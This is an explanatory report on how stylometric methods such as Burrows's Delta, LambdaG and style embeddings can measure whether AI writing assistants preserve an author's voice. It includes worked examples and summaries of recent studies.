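# Measuring whether AI editing preserves an author's voice

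## What voice means here and what an edit is compared with

AI writing assistants correct, polish and rewrite people's drafts. Most of them run on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Researchers can partly measure whether an edited draft still sounds like the person who wrote it, using methods from stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. Stylometry was developed mostly to work out who wrote disputed texts, and by 2026 several groups were applying it to AI editing.

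Suppose someone types this to a colleague:

> Me and Dana was going to fix the rota but, honestly, it never happened, so thats on us.

A grammar corrector returns:

> Dana and I were going to fix the rota but, honestly, it never happened, so that's on us.

An assistant with instructions to make the message more professional might return:

> Although Dana and I had planned to revise the schedule, this was not completed, and we take full responsibility for the oversight.

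Both versions fix the errors. The rewrite also drops "honestly", the contraction, and the "but" and "so" that joined the clauses, and it replaces "that's on us" with a stock corporate apology. It changes the meaning slightly, too. "Not completed" suggests that somebody started, and "oversight" suggests that they forgot, though the writer gave no reason. Even the correction can affect the writer's voice, because "Me and Dana" breaks a schoolbook rule but is also a habit if the writer uses it in every message.

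### Voice, style and register

Voice here means the habits of wording, grammar, punctuation and stance (the writer's attitude to what they are saying, as shown by words like "honestly") that make a person's writing recognisable. Literary critics usually mean more than that, but any measure of voice has to narrow the concept. *Voice Under Revision* (Van Nuenen, 2026), a study of how LLMs rewrite personal stories, acknowledges that literary theory ties voice to identity and social location, but measures it through 13 countable markers, including contractions, first-person pronouns and commas.

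Style is a broader term than voice. Wang (2026), in *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift*, separates the formal choices visible in a single text from authorial style, the choices a writer makes repeatedly across texts. Voice depends on these repeated choices, which no one observes directly. An analyst estimates them from a reference sample of the writer's earlier, unassisted writing, such as some emails and perhaps a few essays, so anything unusual about that sample affects the estimate.

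Register is variation in language that comes from the situation rather than the person. The author of the rota message, for example, would presumably write differently when addressing a judge. Though easy to define, the distinction is hard to apply, as Grieve (2023) shows in *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis*. The study compares 130 newspaper columns by William Hague with 130 by Charles Moore, two British conservatives of similar age and education who wrote for the same paper. A standard stylometric analysis told them apart, and an analysis designed to describe registers found nearly the same pattern, with one columnist leaning towards narrative and past events and the other towards exposition with heavier noun phrases. Grieve concludes that authors differ because each writes in a slightly different register, even when they do the same job.

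Two columnists are weak evidence for a general theory, and Wang leaves the question open. But if Grieve is right, no measure can completely separate voice from register. An editor that makes a chatty email formal also changes some of the features that identify its author.

### Why small words became evidence

Scholars once attributed texts from checklists of striking traits, such as an unusual noun or a pet phrase. Kestemont (2014) explains in *Function Words in Authorship Attribution* that rare traits often belong to a topic or genre, so their absence proves little, and that forgers copy them first. Argamon and Levitan, in *Measuring the Usefulness of Function Words for Authorship Attribution*, credit Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace with the alternative of using the most frequent words in the language. Mosteller and Wallace studied the Federalist Papers, eighteenth-century American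 political essays, some of disputed authorship. Many of the most frequent words are function words, which are grammatical words such as "the", "but" and "of". Kestemont compares this approach to that of Giovanni Morelli, a nineteenth-century critic who attributed paintings by how the ears, hands and feet were painted, since a patron or a fashion might have dictated the rest.

The case for function words is that everyone who writes in a language must use them, and they are so common that even a modest text supplies many observations. They make up less than 0.04% of our vocabulary but over half of the words in daily speech. They also depend less on topic than nouns do, and writers seem to choose them without much attention. Their frequencies can be used to tell writers apart, though imperfectly. In an experiment Wang describes, eight Dutch literature students each wrote nine texts on fixed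 topics. Comparing the frequencies of 60 function words identified the right one of two writers 81.5% of the time. Using 50 function words and eight punctuation marks raised that to 88.1%.

The claims about topic and attention are weaker than the other two. In a collection of Greek newspaper articles, four of ten frequent function words varied with the topic. Kestemont admits that the evidence on attention comes from readers, who tend to miss the "f" in "of" when they count letters, and that writers may be more deliberate. Grieve adds that writers of carefully edited prose have reread every word many times, and that an unconscious habit is not necessarily distinctive.

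A habit such as using "but" is useful for checking an edit if the author does it regularly and other people do it differently. It hardly matters whether the author chose the word on purpose. The old worry about forgers also applies here, because an AI editor told to keep the voice may well keep the one colourful phrase and smooth out the small words around it.

### Who wrote this, or did she write this?

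Authorship attribution picks the most likely author from several candidates. Authorship verification decides whether two texts, or a text and a set of texts, have the same author. In *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric*, Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024) describe the version of verification that matters most here, which is deciding whether the known author of a set of documents also wrote a document of unknown authorship. The same test can check an edit, with the reference sample as the set and the edited text as the unknown document.

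Attribution is a worse fit because the result depends on who the other candidates are. Wang cites one method that was almost always right with two candidates and right 46% of the time with 10,000 bloggers. A rewritten email could lose most of its author's habits and still be attributed to the right person because no other candidate writes about the rota.

Attribution does suit a different job, grading an editor across many writers. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, train an attribution model on people's original writing and then test it on other messages by the same people, before and after an AI rewrite. The loss of accuracy is what they call the Idiolect Erasure Rate (an idiolect is one person's own version of a language):

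$$\text{IER} = \text{accuracy on originals} - \text{accuracy on rewrites}$$

They say that this number applies to the combination of assistant, instruction, attribution model and collection of texts. A writer can't use it to judge whether an edit preserved their voice in a particular email.

Some verification methods use only the known author's texts and accept a new text if it is similar enough to them. Others also need "impostor" texts by other people, and accept the new text only if it is consistently closer to the author's texts than to the impostors'. Nini and colleagues cite a review that found impostor methods tend to do better. This is a problem for a tool that has only one user's files.

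The analogy with authorship verification also has a limit. Verification normally assumes that each text has one author, but an edited text has two contributors, and we already know who wrote the draft. A yes-or-no answer is therefore of little use. The score behind it is more useful because it measures how well the edited text would pass as the author's own.

### Draft, author and model

One can compare an edited text with its draft, with the author's earlier writing, or with the model's own writing. These comparisons can give different answers, though people often treat them as one question.

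Comparing an edit with its draft shows how much has changed. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) use an edit ratio, which is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the edit, divided by the length of the longer text. If commas are ignored, the corrected rota message has 4 substitutions in 18 words, a ratio of 0.22. The professional rewrite has 19 changes and the longer text is 22 words, so the ratio is 0.86.

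The ratio carries no information about direction. Say the same writer never uses "however", and drafts "I wanted to come, but the trains were off, so I stayed home." An editor that replaces "but" with "however" has changed one word in 13, a ratio of 0.08. That is a lighter touch than the grammar correction, and yet it moves the text away from the author. Now say the writer is in a hurry and pastes in a template: "Please be advised that the meeting has been rescheduled to Thursday." An editor that has seen the writer's old messages turns this into "Heads up, we've moved the meeting to Thursday." The ratio is 0.64, most of the draft has gone, and the result sounds more like its author than the draft did. (Single sentences are far too short to score in practice, but the same thing can happen over whole pages.)

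A check on voice therefore needs the reference sample as well as the draft. The obvious procedure is to score both versions against it:

$$\text{shift} = s(\text{edit}, R) - s(\text{draft}, R)$$

Here *R* is the reference sample and *s* is any similarity score. The score might come from counts of common words, as in Burrows's Delta (with the sign reversed, since Delta is a distance), or from a style embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text's style. A negative shift means that the editor moved the text away from the author's past writing. Comparing the edit with the draft cancels out much of the effect of topic and occasion, which the two usually share. A low score for the edit alone might only mean that the old emails were about something else.

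A separate comparison is between the edit and the model's fingerprint, the recognisable style that language models leave in what they write. Shan and colleagues give reason to doubt that a text moving away from its author's style must be moving towards the model's. They had three open-weight models edit human documents under 31 different instructions, then compared the edits with human writing and with text that models had written from scratch, using 14 features such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. Their classifier separated edited from machine-written text with an AUC of 0.98, where AUC is the chance of ranking a random pair correctly and 0.5 is guessing. It separated edited from human text less well, at 0.80, so on those features edited text was not just a weaker form of machine prose. The edits did carry other traces, since EditLens, a detector trained to spot AI editing,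 separated edited from human text at 0.97. The study did not compare the edits with the same authors' other writing, so it does not show whether they kept anyone's voice.

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured similarity to both the author's writing and the model's. Their 81 participants revised LLM drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. The revisions moved the drafts towards each participant's unassisted writing and away from the LLM's style, but the finished texts were still closer to the LLM's style than to the participant's. The researchers point out that a text has many stylistic features, so it can become more similar to one reference whether or not it becomes less similar to another.

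*MixDetect* (2026) presents a model that estimates the "magnitude" of AI editing from the finished text, as the product of how much of the text the AI edited and how strongly. The estimate reflects traces of AI editing, though it is easily mistaken for a comparison with the draft. It rises with AI editing, falls when people revise AI text, and barely changes when one person edits another's work. A heavy-handed human editor could presumably badly damage an author's voice without affecting the estimate much.

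### From fixing commas to revising a machine's draft

Minimal correction, the lightest kind of editing, fixes only clear errors of grammar, spelling and punctuation. *How Far Can Prompting Go for Minimal-Edit Ukrainian Grammatical Error Correction?* (2026) identifies it as the right setting for assistants that must preserve an author's voice. Polishing, which researchers call fluency editing, also rewords and restructures sentences so that they read better. A full rewrite, or paraphrase, keeps the meaning but may replace everything else.

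Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, compared minimal correction, grammar correction and paraphrasing on 450 essays by learners of English. One Hindi speaker had written "searches the way how to learn english". Minimal correction changed this to "searches for the way to learn English". GPT-4o-mini, told only to correct the grammar, produced "searches for ways to learn English", and its paraphrase was "seeks ways to improve their skills". The researchers then measured how much each version differed, word by word, from a human expert's minimal corrections. The uncorrected essays differed by 13.0%, GPT-4o-mini's grammar corrections by about twice as much (26.3%), and its paraphrases by 54.2%.

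The name of an instruction is a poor guide to what the editor does. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) give a worse case in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. A student had argued that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, changed the claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and removed the "perhaps". The main experiment also gave the models an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have invited some changes of content, but hardly a reversal of the student's argument. The researchers cite a copyediting norm of small, targeted changes that keep the author's voice.

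In post-editing, the model writes the draft and a person revises it, as in the wedding-vows study. A high edit ratio then reflects the person's work and is probably a good sign. There is no human draft to score, so measuring voice depends entirely on comparisons with the author's earlier writing and with the model's style. Everyday use doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Uluslu and colleagues note that people go back and forth with an assistant, rejecting some edits and putting their own phrases back. Their experiment, like many others, tested only a single pass.

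### What similarity to past writing leaves out

Using any of these scores to measure voice assumes that statistical similarity to a person's earlier writing is an adequate proxy for voice. That is reasonable up to a point, since people repeat their writing habits and those repetitions can be counted. But Malik and Awan say that their rate measures whether a computer can attribute a text, not whether people who know the writer would recognise it. Baumler and colleagues suggest that the features that dominate a style embedding may not be the ones writers care about.

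Counting words mostly misses an author's ideas. Swapping "perks" and "cons" in the student's sentence reverses the argument but leaves the count of every word unchanged. Counting words is little better at capturing humour. Another student in the essays that Abdulhai and colleagues used had joked that self-driving cars sound like something out of *Back to the Future*. Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced the film with "futuristic fiction". Any reader would notice the loss, but it would barely change a count of function words.

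Some authors want an edit to change their voice. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) observes that suggestions that clash with a writer's usual register or cadence can feel like importing someone else's voice, but a new manager may want to sound less apologetic, and a language learner may be glad to lose the phrasings that mark their essays as theirs. For these writers, a fall in similarity can be a success. A writer's style can also change unintentionally. Wang quotes the linguist Andrea Nini's view that the comparison of style to a fingerprint holds only within "a specific time window", so a reference sample of ten-year-old emails may no longer match how the author writes.

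## Counting words, letters and punctuation

The measured shift between a draft and its edit depends on the similarity score used, and the oldest scores use counts. A program splits a text into words and punctuation marks, counts how often each item on a list appears, and divides each count by the length of the text, so that a long report and a short email are roughly comparable. The result is a set of rates, such as 48 uses of "I" per 1,000 words.

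Small decisions at this stage can create large false differences. If the author's old emails contain straight apostrophes and the editor returns curly ones, a program that treats them as different characters will count every contraction as missing. Someone who signs each email "Best wishes" will seem to use the word "best" unusually often. Nini and colleagues removed greetings, signatures and quoted text from the emails in their study, and normalised the apostrophes in a collection of news articles, before comparing the texts.

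### What the counts pick up

Function-word rates reflect how someone joins clauses ("but", "so", "although") and builds noun phrases ("the", "of"). An analyst can take the words from a grammarian's list or use the most frequent words in a collection of texts. Wang points out that a frequency list catches words like "cuz" that do a grammatical job but appear on no standard list. A frequency list that is too long also includes topic words. Wang describes a comparison of forty newspaper columnists in which a moderately selective list identified the right author 90% of the time with two candidates and 45% of the time with all forty. Looser lists included content words and did worse, and stricter ones left too few words to count.

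The type of writing also affects these rates. Wang cites a study of weblogs in which diary-like entries had more first-person forms and entries that commented on outside material had more third-person ones. An early pilot study found that one writer's literary criticism looked different from his crime fiction, while crime fiction by different writers looked alike.

The frequency of personal pronouns depends especially heavily on topic, since a complaint about a boiler needs fewer of them than an apology to a friend. Stylometrists sometimes drop pronouns from their word lists for that reason. Dropping them would probably be a mistake when checking an edit, because the draft and the edit are about the same thing. If "I" falls from 45 to 33 per 1,000 words between the two, a difference in topic doesn't explain the drop.

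Contractions are a fairly direct sign of informality. Their rate per 1,000 words depends partly on how many phrases the writer could have contracted, so a better measure is the share of those phrases that the writer did contract. A counter that looks for apostrophes will miss the "thats" in the rota message.

Character n-grams are runs of a few consecutive characters, including spaces and punctuation. The word "thats" contains the three-character runs "tha", "hat" and "ats", and correcting it to "that's" replaces "ats" with "at'" and "t's". Counting these runs picks up spelling, word endings, emoticons and function words without anyone having to list them. Wang reports a comparison of 39 kinds of feature in which runs of two and three characters were the most successful single kind.

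Character runs are also hard to interpret, and they depend partly on topic. Nini and colleagues give the example of "f th", which occurs in "of the" and "if the" but also in "grief therapy". Wang describes a fan-fiction experiment in which a classifier based on three-character runs identified every author correctly, but its accuracy fell to 44.6% on stories set in fictional worlds that were missing from its training data for those authors. Van Nuenen uses the overall variety of three-character runs as one of 13 markers and calls it topic-invariant. Topic may well affect this variety less than it affects the frequency of any one run, but the fan-fiction result is a reason to check.

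Punctuation identifies authors surprisingly well for so few symbols. Adding it to the columnists' word list raised accuracy with forty candidates from 45% to 61%. Another set of experiments compared ten kinds of three-character sequence. Those with a punctuation mark in the middle were the worst at telling authors apart within a single domain, but the best on a collection where the topic changed. However, other people and programs also add commas to an author's text. Wang notes that a study that separated 651 authors by punctuation alone could not distinguish an author's habits from an editor's. Published articles may therefore be a poor guide to how their author punctuates.

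Misspellings and emoji can be very distinctive, but many short texts contain none. Among Reddit users who use emoji, emoji features worked about as well when the training and test posts came from different forums as when they came from the same one, while the accuracy of more traditional features fell by 26.6 percentage points. An editor asked to correct errors will remove misspellings, so their disappearance doesn't show that the editing was too heavy.

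Average sentence length is easy to compute, but people can easily read too much into it. Three sentences of 12 words each have the same average as sentences of 4, 6 and 26 words, but sound very different. In the Greek newspaper articles mentioned earlier, one author wrote longer sentences than the other on culture but shorter ones on politics.

Measures of vocabulary diversity depend heavily on text length. The simplest divides the number of different words by the total number. The rota message has 18 words, all different, so it gets the maximum score of 1. A thousand-word letter by the same person would score much lower, because it would repeat words like "the" and "to". Statisticians devised indices such as Yule's K to remove this effect, but researchers disagree about whether they succeed. Van Nuenen describes Yule's K as robust to text length, while Wang says that no such index is independent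 of length, and both cite the same 1998 paper. It is safest to compare passages of equal length, but even then, Yule's K was among the measures that separated the Greek articles by topic rather than by author.

Choosing measures carefully can remove much of the influence of topic. In the study of the Greek articles, researchers kept only 22 measures that seemed unaffected by topic. A program's accuracy at guessing the topic then fell from 79.5% to chance, while its accuracy at guessing the author fell only from 96% to 93%. The study covered two authors and two topics, so the same 22 measures might not be neutral elsewhere.

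### Burrows's Delta

No single rate identifies anyone, so the usual approach is to combine many weak clues. Burrows (2002), in *'Delta'*, proposed a simple way to do this as a guide to likely authorship. It has four steps:

1. Take a corpus of texts by many writers and pick its *n* most frequent words.
2. For each word, find its average rate in the corpus and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the texts differ in using it.
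3. Convert each rate in the two texts being compared into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the corpus average.
4. For each word, take the difference between the two z-scores, ignore its sign, and average over all the words.

In symbols, with $f_i(A)$ for the rate of word *i* in text *A*, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ for its corpus average and standard deviation:

$$z_i(A)=\frac{f_i(A)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \Delta(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_i(A)-z_i(B)\right|$$

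The definition in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* allows one side of the comparison to be a group of texts, so the reference sample can contain many emails.

Here is an invented example with only three words. The rates are per 1,000 words, with z-scores in brackets.

| | "the" | "I" | "but" | Delta from earlier writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus average | 50 | 30 | 6 | |
| Corpus standard deviation | 8 | 12 | 2 | |
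| Author's earlier writing | 42 (−1.0) | 48 (+1.5) | 9 (+1.5) | |
| Draft | 44 (−0.75) | 45 (+1.25) | 8 (+1.0) | 0.33 |
| Edit | 52 (+0.25) | 33 (+0.25) | 5 (−0.5) | 1.5 |

The draft's three differences from the author's earlier writing are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, which average 0.33. The edit's are 1.25, 1.25 and 2.0, which average 1.5. Subtracting the edit's average from the draft's gives a shift of −1.17, so the editor has moved the text away from that earlier writing.

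The edit also moved the text close to the corpus average, with all three z-scores near zero. A text with exactly average rates would have a Delta of 1.33 from the author's earlier writing, so the edited text is slightly less like that writing than an average text would be.

Standardising stops the most common words from dominating. The edit has 15 fewer uses of "I" per 1,000 words than the earlier writing and only 4 fewer of "but", yet "but" contributes more to the total because writers in this corpus differ less in how often they use it. The choice of corpus therefore affects every score. If the standard deviation for "but" were 4 instead of 2, the same edit's Delta would drop to 1.17. This is why a Delta from one tool can't be compared with a Delta from another.

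Three words are enough to show the arithmetic, but a real comparison needs far more. According to Wang, most measures in the Delta family work best with the 1,000 to 2,000 most frequent words. Many of those words would never occur in a typical email. Readers who want to try the calculation on longer texts can follow Laramée's (2018) free Python lesson.

Cosine Delta, a popular variant, treats each text's z-scores as an arrow and computes the cosine similarity of the two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way. In the example, the draft's similarity to the earlier writing is 0.99 and the edit's is −0.44. The arrows' lengths don't affect the result, so cosine Delta measures the pattern of an author's habits but not their strength. This makes it less sensitive to one extreme value, but also unable to detect caricature. An edit that doubled all the author's deviations from the average would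 score 1, although its ordinary Delta distance from the earlier writing would be 1.33.

The angle is also sensitive to small changes in word frequency when a text is close to average. If the edit used "but" 7 times per 1,000 words instead of 5, its cosine similarity would rise from −0.44 to 0.61, while its ordinary Delta would only fall from 1.5 to 1.17. When the comparison uses hundreds of words instead of three, no single word has that much influence.

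How the rates are calculated also matters. Wang reports an experiment on novels in which each word's count was divided by the combined count of that word and words close to it in meaning, instead of by the length of the text. This roughly counts how often the author chose "but" when "however" would also have worked. With the same list of words, it raised cosine Delta's F1 score from 0.908 to 0.959. F1 penalises both missed and mistaken attributions and has a maximum of 1.

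Wang's survey also reports that Delta, when applied to translated novels, usually identifies the original author and not the translator, even though the translator chose every word. Something of the author evidently survives in the word frequencies, perhaps through the subject, the characters or the way the story is told. An AI rewrite could get a good Delta score for a similar reason, even if the AI had replaced much of the author's wording. Comparing the rewrite with the draft helps less than usual here, because both versions would share whatever survives.

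### LambdaG, a method from forensic linguistics

Delta ignores word order. It can show that someone uses "so" a lot, but not that they tend to follow it with a pronoun and "cant". Nini and colleagues designed LambdaG, a verification method for use in legal cases, to account for such sequences.

A program first hides the topic by keeping function words and punctuation and replacing most other words with a label for their part of speech. In an example from *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026), "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N".

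The program then builds a small statistical model of the author's grammar from the masked reference sample. The model estimates how likely each possible next word or label is, given up to nine preceding words and labels in the sentence. If the sample doesn't contain that exact sequence, the model falls back on shorter ones. The program also builds 100 comparison models, each from the same number of sentences drawn at random from other people's writing.

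Finally, it goes through the questioned text one word or label at a time and asks how much more probable each is under the author's model than under the comparison models. In the formula, $t_k$ is the word or label at position *k*, $t_{<k}$ is what comes before it in the sentence, $G_A$ is the author's model and $G_1$ to $G_r$ are the comparison models:

$$\lambda_G=\sum_{k}\frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\log\frac{P(t_k\mid t_{<k};\,G_A)}{P(t_k\mid t_{<k};\,G_j)}$$

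If a "but" is four times as probable under the author's model as under every comparison model, it adds log 4 to the total. A word that is equally probable under all the models adds nothing, so a phrase that everyone uses, such as "of the", counts for little, however often it occurs.

Nini and colleagues tested LambdaG against seven other methods on twelve collections of texts, where half of the cases had the same author. LambdaG came first on seven collections and second on four. On business emails, with around 800 words on each side of the comparison, it was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the impostors method.

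The best-known alternative is the impostors method, from Koppel and Winter's *Determining if two documents are written by the same author*. It repeats the comparison with impostor texts many times, using a different random subset of features each time. The idea is that only the real author's text will remain the closest match as the features change. *Authorship Verification Using the Impostors Method* describes a version with 100 rounds.

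Masking topic words made LambdaG more accurate on all twelve collections, by between 0.5 and 8 percentage points. This is useful for checking edits, because a tool that ignores content words won't score an edit as closer to the author's voice just because the names and nouns are unchanged.

The results were weaker for formal writing, at 78.2% on academic papers and 70.5% on news articles, the lowest of the twelve. The researchers warn that newspaper editors had often reworked the articles before publication, which may have distorted the authors' styles. While cleaning the articles, the researchers had also removed so many sentences that the text no longer read continuously, which could also explain the low result.

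LambdaG needs writing by other people for comparison, preferably of the same kind as the text being tested. When researchers tested it on chat logs using comparison models built from academic papers, accuracy fell by 0.27, from 0.955. The impostors method does worse in similar conditions. In an earlier test on chat logs, it dropped from 0.92 to 0.54 when the impostors were business emails or academic articles. All published tests of LambdaG so far are in English.

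Raw scores can mislead when comparing drafts with edits, because the method adds up evidence word by word and so gives longer texts more extreme scores. A raw score of 4 should mean that the evidence is 10,000 times more likely if the author wrote the text than if someone else did, but Barlow and colleagues found many scores between 50 and 100, and one above 3,000. They suspect that the method counts each repetition of a habit as new evidence. An editor that cut a draft in half could therefore roughly halve its score, even while keeping all of the author's habits.

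Forensic analysts usually rescale the scores using pairs of texts whose authorship they know. Barlow and colleagues propose two simpler corrections. One divides the score by the square root of the number of words and punctuation marks. The other multiplies it by the proportion of items that occur only once in the masked text, which lowers the scores of repetitive texts more. This second correction beat the usual rescaling in about 45% of tests over 15 collections. It was designed for evidence in court, and it is unclear whether it suits comparisons between a draft and its edit.

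Repetition can also distort LambdaG's results. Barlow and colleagues recall the case of Jamie Starbuck, who sent emails in his wife Debbie's name. He had noticed that she used a lot of semicolons, so he used even more. Without a correction, LambdaG could count each one as further evidence that she wrote the emails. An AI editor that has learned from a writer's old emails that they like dashes might likewise use too many. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) report that linguists caught Starbuck because his wife's semicolons had a different grammatical function from his. They also found that LambdaG and several other methods could still distinguish GPT-4o's imitations of people's writing from their real writing.

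### Seeing which habits changed

The main advantage of counted features is that a writer can see what produced the score. In the worked example, "but" accounts for 2.0 of the 4.5 points of difference between the edit and the earlier writing, and "the" and "I" account for 1.25 each. The Delta of 1.5 alone gives the writer nothing to act on. A tool could also report that the edit removed three of every eight uses of "but", and the writer could then put some back or decide that the draft had too many.

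LambdaG can do the same for phrases, because its total is the exact sum of a contribution from each word. Nini and colleagues used this to highlight the words that mattered most. In one restaurant review, they included "cant" without its apostrophe, following "so" and a pronoun, a sequence that only one other author in the collection used. In some chat messages, they included "she didn't" at the start of a message. Hardly anyone would list these among their habits of style, and an editor correcting punctuation would remove the first.

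In short texts, though, a visible change may be due to chance. Someone who uses "but" 9 times per 1,000 words will use it about twice in a 200-word email. One more or one fewer "but" changes the rate by 5 per 1,000 words, or 2.5 standard deviations in the example above. That could move the three-word Delta by 0.83, more than twice the draft's distance from the author's earlier writing.

Delta ignores the sign of each difference, so chance differences add to the distance whichever way they go, and using more words in the calculation doesn't average them out to zero. Short texts therefore tend to look further from every author, including their own. An editor that only shortened a draft could appear to have damaged its voice.

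## Authorship models and style embeddings

An authorship model learns its own features, whereas Delta and LambdaG use features that a person chose in advance, such as common words or masked grammar. Researchers train a neural network on a large number of texts labeled by author until its output separates one author from another. The output for each text is a style embedding, usually a list of several hundred numbers. The main disadvantage compared with counting words is that nobody can say what any one of those numbers stands for.

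### Learning from who wrote what

The usual method is contrastive training. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) sets out its ingredients: an anchor text, a "positive" by the same author, and "negatives" by other people. One round of training works like this:

1. Take a batch of texts that includes two by each author.
2. Run each text through the network to get its embedding.
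3. Measure how similar the anchor's embedding is to the positive's and to each negative's.
4. Compute a loss, which is high if any negative is about as similar to the anchor as the positive is, or more so.
5. Adjust the network slightly so that the loss falls.

Over many batches, this pulls texts by one author together and pushes texts by different authors apart. With *a* for the anchor, *p* for the positive, *n* for each negative and *s* for similarity, the loss is:

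$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s(a,p)/\tau}}{e^{s(a,p)/\tau}+\sum_{n}e^{s(a,n)/\tau}}$$

The temperature, τ, controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose τ is 0.1, the anchor's similarity to the positive is 0.6, and its similarities to two negatives are 0.5 and 0.2. The fraction is then 0.72 and the loss is 0.33. If training raises the similarity to the positive to 0.8 and leaves the others unchanged, the fraction rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05.

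This formula doesn't define style, so anything that links an author's texts will lower the loss, including leaving out apostrophes or always writing about Arsenal. The choice of negatives therefore matters a lot. If they are random posts about cookery and tax, the model can pick out a positive about football by topic alone. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) makes the task harder by using a search formula to find texts by other authors that share the anchor's wording, which then serve as negatives.

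### From two embeddings to one score

The standard way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which cosine Delta applies to z-scores:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom removes the effect of their lengths. Suppose a model gave two-number embeddings of (0.6, 0.8) to an author's earlier emails, (0.8, 0.6) to a draft and (1, 0) to the edited version. All three have length 1, so the bottom of the fraction is 1. The draft's similarity to the earlier emails is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the edited version's is 0.6, so the shift is −0.36.

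Each embedding depends on a single text, so a tool can embed the reference sample once and reuse the result for every edit. *Contrastive Learning for Authorship Verification* (2026) contrasts this with pair classification, where the model takes both texts as one joined input. A pair classifier can relate particular passages in the two texts to each other, but it has to run again for every new pair.

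A cosine similarity score doesn't show which features of a text produced it, but changing the text and scoring it again can help show this. Baumler and colleagues did this with an LLM's draft to which a participant had added two lines, typing "anotjer" for "another" and leaving out the space after two commas. The additions raised the draft's similarity to the participant's unassisted writing from 0.57 to 0.80. When the researchers corrected the errors, as a proofreader would, the similarity fell to 0.70. The missing spaces were a habit of the participant, who had left out the space after all six commas in their unassisted writing.

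### LUAR, the Wegmann model and StyleDistance

*Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano et al., 2021) introduced LUAR, which other researchers often use as a baseline. Its main version was trained on comments by a million Reddit users. Each training batch contained two collections of comments from each of 128 users, chosen at random rather than matched by topic. Every collection therefore had one positive, the same user's other collection, and 254 negatives from other users. The network took short excerpts from up to 16 comments and combined them into a single embedding of 512 numbers.

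They also set the temperature at 0.01, which affects how to read the scores. At that setting, if the positive's similarity is 0.1 higher than every negative's, its term in the formula is about 22,000 times as large as each of theirs. The loss is then almost zero, whether the similarities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.5 and 0.4. Because training rewards the right order rather than particular values, a cosine of 0.6 can't be read as a 60% probability, and cosines from different models can't be compared.

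The paper's main finding is that these models are not universal, despite the word in its title. The Reddit model transferred fairly well. It placed the right author among its top eight matches for 69% of 35,000 Amazon reviewers and 42% of more than 16,000 fan-fiction writers, compared with 83% and 51% for models trained on those kinds of text. When tested on Reddit, the Amazon model scored only 24% and the fan-fiction model 12%. Rivera Soto and colleagues attribute the Reddit model's success to the number of Reddit users and the range of topics they write about. None of the three collections is much like work email.

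*Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022) changed how negatives were chosen. For each of 210,000 anchor posts on Reddit, the negative was a post by someone else in the same conversation. The positive could be any other post by the anchor's author, and only 27% of positives came from the anchor's conversation. A model that matched posts by topic would therefore often have chosen the negative. This report calls the resulting embedding the Wegmann model, though some later papers call it CISR.

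To find out what the model had learned, the researchers sorted posts into seven clusters by their embeddings and read a few hundred from each. In one cluster, 97% of posts had no final punctuation mark. Another contained most of the posts with a lower-case "i" and most of those with "didnt". In a third, 90% of posts used curly apostrophes, which were almost absent elsewhere. The researchers point out that such details are the easiest to spot by eye, so the model may also pick up subtler ones. But a switch to curly apostrophes could still distort this score, as it can distort word counts.

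Both models assume that texts by the same person share a style. *StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses artificial examples in which the style is known. GPT-4 wrote 100 pairs of sentences for each of 40 features, such as contractions, long words and the active voice. The two sentences in a pair say the same thing, but only one has the feature, or has more of it. In one example for the active voice, the anchor is a sentence that begins "I adored" and describes a designer handbag. The positive is also active but is about tropical diseases, while the negative is about the same handbag but is passive ("was adored by me"). Human annotators agreed with the labels 92% of the time. The final model was trained half on these examples and half on the Reddit posts used for the Wegmann model.

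The list of features is a limitation. It includes humour and positive sentiment, which many people would call content. It also omits habits like starting every email with "Right,", which the model could learn only from the Reddit half.

### When the topic gives the author away

Suppose the writer of the rota message has sent forty emails about rotas. An AI rewrite in stiff corporate prose might still score as similar to those emails because it is also about a rota. Researchers call this content leakage. Comparing the edit's score with the draft's removes only some of it, because the topic's contribution to the score stays high whatever the editor does to the style. A model with content leakage will therefore tend to understate the loss of voice. It may also lower the score when an editor replaces "rota" with "schedule", though that changes the writer's voice less than cutting "honestly" does.

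One test for leakage is to remove the topic clues and see how far accuracy falls. Wegmann and colleagues trained one version of their model on different-author pairs chosen at random. Its AUC was 0.79 when the different-author pairs in the test were also random, but only 0.58 when they came from the same conversation. A second version, trained on different-author pairs from the same conversation, scored 0.71 and 0.69 on the same two tests. Its smaller drop suggests that a good part of the first version's success came from topic.

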